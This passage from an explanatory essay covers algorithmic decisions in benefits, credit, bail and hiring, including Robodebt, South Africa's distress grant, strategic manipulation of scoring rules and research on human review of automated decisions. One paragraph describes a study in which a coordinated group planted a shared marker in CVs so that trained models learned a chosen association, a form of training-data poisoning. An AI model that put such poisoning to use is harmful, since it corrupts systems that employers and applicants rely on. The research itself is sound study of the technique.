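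Another difficulty is that a majority may benefit from the harm. If the insurer ignored the pattern, it would expect to pay an average of £1,500 per person. Using it saves the 90,000 people without the pattern £500 each, and costs the other 10,000 an extra £4,500 each. If everyone voted for the option that lowered their own bill, they would vote nine to one to let the insurer use the pattern. But voters don't always put their own bills first. Since 2014 American law has barred most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill.

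Kasy proposes panels whose members are drawn by lot, as jurors are, to represent the people a system affects. Each panel would meet regularly, learn about the system and decide what it should maximise. Members would hear from the people who stand to lose, which voters in a ballot might not. A company also couldn't pack the panel with its supporters.

A small panel can still leave out the people who most need representation. If the insurer's customers chose 20 members at random, the panel would include two people with the pattern on average, but would have a 12% chance of including none. The organisers could reserve places for them, but only if they knew in advance which groups the system would harm. They would also need independent experts, or the insurer could choose the evidence the panel heard.

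Panels also need the power to make institutions follow their decisions. Crooks and colleagues note that citizen juries and assemblies have let people express their views but have not yet given them the power to decide. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare model despite the Participation Council's objections.

### Data strikes and coordinated changes

People can also act together without a new institution. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated "data strikes", in which users of a film recommendation system withheld their ratings. They found that strikes could be effective, but usually need a lot of people because of diminishing returns. If the formula for language models applied, losing a random tenth of the data would raise the data term by only about 3%, and losing half would raise it by 21%.

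Changing the data can take far fewer people. For *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues trained models to recognise skills in tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs. They simulated a group whose members added the same inconspicuous marker to their CVs and paired it with a skill the group had chosen. The models learned to associate the marker with that skill, even when the group supplied less than 1% of the CVs.

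A strike removes information that many other records also contain, while a coordinated change adds a pattern that no other record contradicts. States may benefit similarly, since Waight and colleagues suggest that institutions influence models most when they express key ideas in consistent phrases. But a platform that discovers the freelancers' marker can delete it, and freelancers outside the group could lose work to its members.

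When some publishers withdraw their data, those that remain can also gain influence. Li and colleagues divided state media outlets into editorially independent and government-controlled ones. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web collections in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The percentages above use the 2025 classifications for every year, but with the 2022 classifications the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

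Many of the people with most at stake can't join a data strike. A claimant who refuses to give DWP her bank statements may lose her benefit. Even on social media, refusing takes time and knowledge. Crooks and colleagues describe a woman who spent months asking a platform for the data it held about her without getting what she wanted.

### Computing power, expertise and legal authority

An AI's behaviour depends on more than who controls its training data. Andrew Trask, who runs OpenMined, a charity that builds tools for controlling data, says that whoever controls the training data decides how the AI will behave. But Obermeyer's team changed which patients a model selected by giving it a new target, without collecting different data. The hospital already held the records that revealed the original algorithm's bias, but it took outside experts to find the bias.

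Computing power may be easier to control than data, at least for language models. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains a dataset can copy it without taking it from its owner and carry it on a hard drive. Training a large model requires data centres and specialised chips, which only a few companies supply. But a model as small as Amsterdam's welfare model needs very little computing power. Kasy says that in fields where data is scarcer than text, data is usually a tighter limit than computing power.

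Some developers can generate the data they lack. A program that plays chess against itself can produce as many games as it needs, because the rules determine who won. A model could also write a million imaginary benefit claims, but no rule determines whether an invented claimant is honest, so the claims would reflect only the patterns and assumptions the model already had.

Radsch argues that good synthetic text depends on models that learned from real text, so newcomers still depend on the companies that hold the real text. Hausenloy and colleagues think that synthetic data could eventually replace human text as the main source of training data, which would weaken anyone whose power comes from owning text. It would have less effect on an agency that is the only one able to see how real cases turn out.

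In government, legal authority often comes before control of data. DWP can require banks to flag accounts because Parliament gave it that power, and a company with better data couldn't stop anyone's benefit. Amsterdam had the data, the developers and a working model when an official stopped its pilot. Kasy's argument fits private platforms and lenders better, because the company that holds the data usually also chooses the objective.

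Legal authority can also open data to outsiders. Because data is easy to copy, it is hard to keep from people who would misuse it, but an agency could also give an auditor its training cases and go on using them itself. Claimants' privacy is a good reason to limit who sees the cases, but a weaker reason to refuse an independent auditor who has to follow the same confidentiality rules as the agency's staff.

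## Control of the records about each person

A model trained on good data still gives a wrong answer if the record about the person is wrong. *Data Access and AI Explainability* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a simple credit score that starts at 800 points and falls by 25 for every late payment or credit inquiry. Suppose a lender requires 760 points. A borrower with one inquiry has 775 and gets the loan, but if her phone company wrongly reports a late payment, she has 750 and is refused. The phone company's error changes the lender's decision, even though the lender's rule is sound and the phone company doesn't know about the loan application.

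An input record can combine facts from several suppliers, and the person it describes often can't correct them herself.

| Supplier | Example | Typical error | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Income declared on a claim | A forgotten or false answer | The person, if the agency accepts changes |
| The agency | A note that she missed an appointment | A wrong date or a missing reason | The agency |
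| Another public body | Annual earnings held by a tax office | Out of date, or collected for another purpose | The other body |
| Customers | Passengers' ratings of an Uber driver | Spite or prejudice | The platform |
| A credit bureau or data broker | An arrest or an unpaid debt | Someone else with the same name | The bureau or broker |

In 2011, a Californian car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion had marked his report as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert and told him about the alert in a separate letter. More than 8,000 other people had the same kind of alert on their files.

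An institution may also alter the data before using it. Pasquale imagines a lender that collects 500 data points about each applicant, including the websites she visits, the food she buys and the music she plays. One applicant, Alice, appears to have opened a newspaper's website 50 times in a day. The lender assumes this is a browser fault and deletes the record of those visits. Alice could get a copy of everything the lender collected and still not know which data it used to score her.

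### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme could reach a wrong decision even when all the records were correct. Australian benefits depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual earnings. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software that spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the recipient had declared. If the two didn't match, the recipient received a letter asking them to disprove the debt or pay it, as LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, explains.

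Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Anna earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims the benefit for the 13 fortnights of the second half, when she earns nothing. The software averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore reduces her benefit by half of A$900, or A$450, in each of the 13 fortnights and calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

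Two other people, Ben and Carla, claim for the same 13 fortnights and also earn A$26,000 over the year, but hide their earnings from the department. Ben earns it all while claiming, and Carla earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year.

| | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Ben | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |
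| Carla | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The annual total is the same for all three, so no formula can use it to tell them apart. Averaging gives the right answer only for Carla, whose income is steady. A report by the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, described in ANU Reporter, found that the scheme wrongly assumed stable earnings for many people on benefits, and that experts had long known this. A mismatch with the tax office's figure could reasonably have prompted a question, since Ben and Carla did owe money.

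The department instead treated the mismatch as a debt unless the claimant could disprove it. Claimants often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The department also gave claimants few ways to find out why it had raised a debt.

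The scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the department kept using averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

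A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether it was lawful. The Ombudsman had raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, without result. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Commission also condemned the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, when nobody had told them to keep the evidence. The first recommendation listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) is that the benefits agency design its processes mainly around the people who use them.

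The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* lists more than A$720 million for debts people had paid, A$400 million for other unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation, which is A$280 each for 400,000 people. The claimants went back to court after the inquiry later uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. No payment can fully repair the harm, since the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

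### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic in May 2020. The grant now pays R370 a month to adults under 60 with an income of R624 a month or less. Around 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants against records held by the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Department of Home Affairs. It also asks their banks how much money they received that month.

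The database checks produce errors because the records are out of date. Someone who has left university or lost a job can still appear as a student or an employee, and the agency refuses the grant without asking why the name is there. The bank check uses recent information but does not show what the money was for. If a man lets a neighbour receive R700 through his account, the software counts the R700 as his income and rejects his application.

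Campaigners also complained that the bank check counts money twice when relatives share it. If a woman receives R700 from her uncle and sends all of it to her brother, each account shows a deposit of R700. She and her brother both lose the grant, even though the money amounts to only R350 each.

Appeals could do little about these errors, because applicants weren't allowed to submit new evidence and a tribunal could only review what was already on file.

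Nobody knows how many eligible people the agency has refused. The campaigners relied on a 2021 estimate by researchers and Treasury officials that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, about 35%, were wrongly rejected. The estimate is based on how old the employment data was, not on a count of actual mistakes. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when stricter rules took effect, but those rules also lowered the income limit, so some of the people who lost the grant were no longer eligible.

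The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025), the High Court judge Leonard Twala declared the rules behind both checks invalid. He ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that people must be able to apply in person and submit new evidence on appeal. The government had argued that applicants should keep their entries in its databases up to date. Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.

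The government's defence has some force. Twala agreed that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, and the Treasury argued that no other method shows a person's income as reliably as checking their bank account. It also warned that not counting gifts and loans as income could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. That is a serious budget problem, but the government could address it openly by lowering the income limit. If it saves money through errors in old records instead, the people who lose the grant may be poorer than those who keep it. Twala concluded that the purpose of the checks was to reduce the number of recipients, and an agency with that purpose has a reason not to correct the errors.

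The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the government's lawyers said the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, said that the agency receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99% of them. The high refusal rate doesn't prove that the original decisions were wrong, but an appeal that uses the same records can't confirm that those decisions were right. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court had not given judgment by 25 November.

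The government plans to link more records. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* describes a new data platform, MzansiXchange, that will check grant recipients against other public records to find duplicate and fraudulent claims. The platform is also supposed to connect recipients with jobs and training, so linking the records could help them as well as end their grants.

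### When people change their own records

People sometimes supply false or misleading facts about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models this as a game. An institution announces a rule for approving applicants, who then change their measured features if approval is worth the expense or effort. The institution can anticipate these changes when it writes the rule.

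Suppose people with at least £2,000 in savings usually repay their loans, so a lender approves anyone whose account shows that much. Approval is worth £50 to each applicant. For £5 per £100, an applicant can borrow money for a day to make her balance look bigger. She will spend up to £50 on this, enough to add £1,000 to her balance, so anyone who really has £1,000 or more can now get approved.

The lender can respond by raising the requirement to £3,000. Only people who really have £2,000 can afford to reach it, so the lender approves the right applicants again. But someone with exactly £2,000 has to spend £50 on a pointless transaction, and the lender refuses an honest applicant who has £2,500 but doesn't know the trick. A person with no savings but a rich friend gets the loan. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that rules that are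 harder to manipulate generally put a heavier burden on the people who deserve to pass.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studied cover letters on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, so employers could learn something about a worker's ability from it. Now anyone can produce a tailored letter in seconds. The researchers estimate that when letters no longer carry this information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

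Applicants can also benefit, without lying, from knowing which software will read their CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu and colleagues, found in simulations that applicants who wrote their CVs with the same language model the employer used to assess them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

Officials who fill in the records used to award benefits may manipulate them. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that suspiciously many households began to score just below the cutoff after local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s. The pattern was stronger where local elections were closely fought.

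These cases are the best argument for keeping a formula secret. People can't easily fake what an agency measures if they don't know what it is. But a claimant who doesn't know which facts the agency used can't point out that one of them is wrong, so secrecy also makes the agency's mistakes harder to correct. Secrecy also works better against some people than others. Colombian officials had the formula, and consultants can learn a rule by watching many cases, but a first-time applicant has neither advantage.

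The conflict is smaller when an agency discloses the record but not the formula. Anna could learn that the department had assumed an income of A$1,000 a fortnight without learning how it chose which claims to check. She couldn't have used the information to cheat, because her employer had already reported her earnings. Secrecy is most useful for facts that applicants can easily change, such as the wording of a CV. An employer that relies heavily on such facts would often do better to measure something else, such as performance on a supervised work test.

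People can change a measured fact about themselves without cheating. A borrower who pays off a debt to improve her score does become a safer borrower, and a lender should want her to know that it helps. The South African bank check gives people a much worse incentive. Brickhill argued that counting one-off gifts encourages people to go hungry to qualify. They could also take the gift in cash, which the bank wouldn't see, so the check is hardest on people who don't hide their gifts.

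### Remedies for wrong records

Rights of access and correction let people find errors that an institution has missed. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. About one in twenty had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for credit.

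Many people lack the expert help those consumers had and don't know which companies hold their files. Pasquale notes that the American law on credit reports doesn't require lenders to disclose the data used in many kinds of algorithmic lending, and that at least one European credit bureau has claimed trade secrecy to limit what it reveals. Companies object to the cost of answering requests. Pasquale replies that economic studies tend to include careful measurements of these costs but little about the benefits, some of which go to people who never make a request. For example, unions and journalists can pool many people's files and find a pattern that no single file would reveal.

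Correction can also fail because other organisations hold copies of the record. If the phone company corrects its own file but the credit bureau keeps the old entry, the borrower's score is still 750. A useful right to correction would require whoever corrects an error to tell everyone who received it, and require anyone who has already based a decision on it to decide again.

HMRC now notifies people before it acts on its Child Benefit checks, so they can object while they still have their money. Robodebt also began with a letter, but notice did little for Anna because she had to find old payslips. A South African applicant could learn about a false entry and still be unable to submit evidence against it. A deadline is fair only if most people can get the evidence in time.

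The burden of proof therefore matters when evidence is missing. Suppose the benefits office with 1,240 flagged claims needs old payslips to settle each one, and a quarter of the payslips no longer exist. If claimants carry the burden, 240 of the 960 people with correct claims have to repay money they don't owe. If the office carries it, 70 of the 280 overpayments go uncollected. Putting the burden on claimants makes sense only if missing an overpayment is more than about 3.4 times as bad as charging someone wrongly.

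The side that can get the evidence more easily should normally have to find it. In Robodebt that was the department, which could order employers to produce payslips. The South African case is less clear, because the bank can report a deposit of R700 but only the applicant knows that it belonged to a neighbour. The agency could reasonably ask her to explain the deposit and accept a credible explanation unless it has evidence to the contrary. The agency would still have to prove its case, but it wouldn't have to guess at facts only she knows.

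A stricter remedy is to limit which databases an institution may link. Every extra check is another chance of a false match. If four databases each wrongly show an income for 5% of eligible people, their errors are independent, and any one match means refusal, then the share of eligible people refused is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, or 18.5%

Requiring two databases to agree would cut this to 1.4%, but would let through people whose undeclared income appears in only one.

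A general ban on linking would also do harm, because it would rule out useful links such as the payroll check that HMRC dropped. Linked records also save claimants from proving the same fact to several offices. Limiting what an institution may do with a match would be better. A match could be enough to approve a payment or prompt a question, while a refusal would need evidence about the period and kind of income that the law refers to.

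### Officials working from the same files

Officials can make bad decisions from poor records without any software. In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office told people who had come lawfully from the Caribbean decades earlier to prove their right to stay, and officials often wanted documents for every year of residence. Some people lost their jobs or homes, and the government deported others. The department had destroyed old landing cards that might have helped them. Putting the burden of proof on individuals did much the same damage as it did in Robodebt.

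An official can also make the mistake of dividing an annual income by 26. But she can see that Anna's income stopped when Anna's job ended, or telephone the employer, if her managers give her the time. Her mistakes are limited to her own cases. Before Robodebt, Australian staff examined about 20,000 mismatches with tax records a year. By late 2016, the automated system was producing about 20,000 letters a week.

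South Africa's lawyers are right that staff can't replace the software for every applicant. At ten minutes each, 15 million applications a month would need about 15,600 full-time officials. If Brickhill's figure is correct, giving ten minutes to each of the million appeals would need about 1,040 officials. That is still expensive, but an accurate database would lead to fewer appeals. The officials would also need permission to look beyond the record the applicant disputes.

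## Whether human review of automated decisions works

Hiring a thousand officials to hear appeals makes sense only if they would correct the software's mistakes. Institutions that automate serious decisions usually promise human review of every case, in which the system recommends and a person decides. They hope to combine the system's accuracy with the person's good sense. Researchers have found that this arrangement usually does better than a person working alone, but on average does worse than the better of the person or the system working alone.

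### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.53. In the 171 results where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35.

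Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of the spread between scores, so that researchers can compare experiments that used different scales:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) / standard deviation

The full formula adds a small correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 means that people with AI average 65.3, a score higher than about 70% of the people working alone get. Now suppose that on a harder test with the same spread, the AI alone averages 70, more than people alone. A g of −0.35 then means that people with AI average 66.5.

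If the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with people deciding alone, and it favours giving the person the system. An institution that could let the system decide by itself needs to know whether adding a person improves the result, and on average adding one made it worse.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this review, including searching for studies, reading them and extracting the numbers. They started from a set of known papers and followed citations to 15,495 more records. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. A model from a different company repeated the checks, and its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, but both models could make the same mistakes. The review's average also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. Smaller experiments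 reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The review also excluded simple predictive models, such as the risk scores that courts and welfare offices use. The same researchers had covered older systems in an earlier manual review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

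| Average g for people with AI | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. It doesn't show that collaboration got worse between 2024 and 2026, because the tasks and systems also changed.

In the 2024 review, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust that advice.

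Ángel Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, people had to identify birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 images.

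Some arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a good system. Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer overturns a share h of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is:

a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. If a is the share of cases the system gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers that she overturns, and h is the share of its right answers that she overturns, then (1 − a) × c has to be greater than a × h. This is the same as c / h being greater than a / (1 − a). If the system is right 73% of the time, she has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to be 19 times as likely. So if an upgrade makes the system more accurate, a reviewer who used to improve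 its decisions can start making them worse, even if she is as good at her job as before.

The experiments may underestimate people, though. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told any participants whether their answers were right. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Where participants received the AI's explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.31). Where participants received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though the margin of error includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

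Few real reviewers get such feedback, because selective labels hide many of their mistakes. An agency that wants its reviewers to learn would have to check a sample of their decisions later and tell them the results.

### Deferring to bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can fail by trusting a system too much. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments of a simplified flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when to act. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

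The tendency to defer to automated systems is called automation bias, and trained staff show it too. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of London police who used live facial recognition. The officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

People also reject good advice from statistical models. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict how well business students would do, and let them base a bonus on either their own predictions or a model's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. People lost more confidence in a model than in a person after seeing them make the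 same mistake.

Deferring too much to an automated system and distrusting it too much are failures that don't cancel out. In the benefits office, a caseworker can clear any of the 1,240 flagged claims so that payment continues. Suppose one caseworker defers to the system and clears 10% of the claims, more or less at random. Another distrusts it and clears 90%, also more or less at random. A third looks carefully at each file.

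| Caseworker | Correct claims cleared, out of 960 | Overpaid claims cleared, out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to the system | 96 | 28 |
| Distrusts the system | 864 | 252 |
| Tells the claims apart | 768 | 56 |

The first two override the system at very different rates, but neither can tell a correct claim from an overpaid one. An agency's override rate alone is therefore no evidence that its review works. None of the three can catch the 120 overpaid claims that the system never flagged, because caseworkers never receive those files.

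Long use of a system might also erode the skills a reviewer needs. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a study of experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of patients in whom they found growths without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study followed only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The result is a reason to monitor reviewers, but it doesn't prove that they lose their skill.

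### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Laboratory participants have little at stake and often little experience. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

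A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which isn't a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the algorithm's lowest risk scores. If more of her 80 missed court or were arrested, her overrides had made the decisions less accurate.

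Selective labels are a problem here too, because the judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release. To deal with this, the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release almost everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. The method assumes the line continues in the same direction, but a more cautious version that extrapolated less gave similar results.

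About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% went on to miss court or be arrested. Angelova and colleagues put the rate for all defendants at 14.7%, which is also the rate to expect if judges released people at random. They point out that releasing everyone would therefore have given a lower rate of misconduct, though the number of incidents would have risen. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, about 13 of whom missed court or were arrested, compared with about 15 if all 100 had been released.

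The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and did not clearly differ from them in experience, politics or legal training, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked, and used them well. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

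These few judges are examples of Meehl's broken-leg exception. Most of their colleagues had access to the same facts but used them badly. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about judges who have time to question the defendant.

A court can't easily allow only the good overrides, because estimates of individual judges' skill are too imprecise and judges' backgrounds do little to predict it. But judges who did badly in the first half of the period tended to do badly in the second half too, so a court that kept records for long enough could learn whose overrides to trust.

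### Recommendations and the fear of blame

A recommendation may change what happens to a judge if she is wrong, as well as informing her about the risk. The discussion so far has assumed only the second effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky's June 2011 bail law to separate the two. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the calculation of risk stayed the same.

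High-risk defendants received no new recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. After the law took effect, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law, and found a rise of about 40%.

Part of this increase occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright used the change in decisions at the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributed a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions near the cutoff to the recommendation itself.

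Her explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge, who can say she followed the state's advice if a released defendant commits a crime. The threshold rule shows how this could work. Suppose a judge treats a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful detention, partly because she fears the newspapers. She will demand bail when the risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the recommendation makes a wrongful release half as bad for her, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 33% now go free without paying, although her estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

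The data fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may also have seen the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason, though a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Whoever sets the cutoff for a recommendation has considerable power, even if a judge formally makes every decision. Before Kentucky's law took effect, judges gave lenient bail in 32% of cases. The state then recommended it for the roughly 90% of defendants who scored below 14 points. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The state could have used the same risk scores to push judges towards more or less detention by changing the cutoff.

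A recommendation to detain works the other way, because a judge who rejects it takes on extra blame if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically that such a judge will sometimes follow the recommendation even when she has good reasons of her own to think it mistaken. In the example above, if defying the advice made a wrongful release six times as bad for her as a wrongful detention, instead of four times, she would detain anyone with a risk above 14%. Training her to be more sceptical of the algorithm would not help if she follows it for fear of blame, even though her behaviour looks like automation bias.

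### Whether required review protects bad systems

Many governments have made human review a condition of using algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other official documents on such review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress the discretion of the person in charge, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that research supports none of these approaches. A reviewer in name only is enough to satisfy the first, and the other two rely on people to recognise a system's errors, which people do badly.

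Green's second argument is that such policies make matters worse by legitimising systems that an agency shouldn't use. When critics question a model's accuracy, the agency can answer that a person always decides. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a model to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county has said the tool has few if any unintended harmful effects because workers are willing to use their own discretion. If workers can't reliably tell when the model is wrong, human review reassures the public without protecting anyone. It also benefits the agency and its supplier, who choose the system but leave junior staff to take the blame for its errors.

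Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to companies' misleading environmental claims. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is of that effect.

Defenders of review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test, because a person who is poor at adjusting ordinary risk scores may still notice an absurd one. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues offers some support for this. It reported that a technical fault had caused Allegheny County's tool to show some wrong scores, and that staff had overridden many of them. Green cites this study but thinks the evidence on the other side is stronger. Robodebt suggests what can happen when no one checks for such errors. A person can also take responsibility for a decision and explain it, which is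 valuable even if she is no more accurate than the machine.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the experiments count everyday errors, while the defenders worry about rare and serious ones. An institution can discover a serious fault without reviewing every case. If a fault affects 5% of decisions, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected decision. Reviewers would need enough time and access to evidence to recognise the error, which is easier to arrange for 100 cases than for 100,000. Sampling doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled until the institution finds the fault and corrects the earlier decisions, so it can't replace the right to object.

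Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and then win public approval. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check came close to meeting the first requirement, because the city compared the model with its caseworkers on real applications and stopped when the results were poor. The proposal would be slow and expensive for minor uses of software, but a benefits office that plans to stop thousands of payments should be able to afford a trial.

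### Ways to share a decision

An institution can give a person and a machine different parts of a decision instead of having the person check a complete one. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. They treat this as a lead for further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 review, only three of more than 100 experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, but could easily have been due to chance.

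The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested this kind of division of work between AI and humans in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

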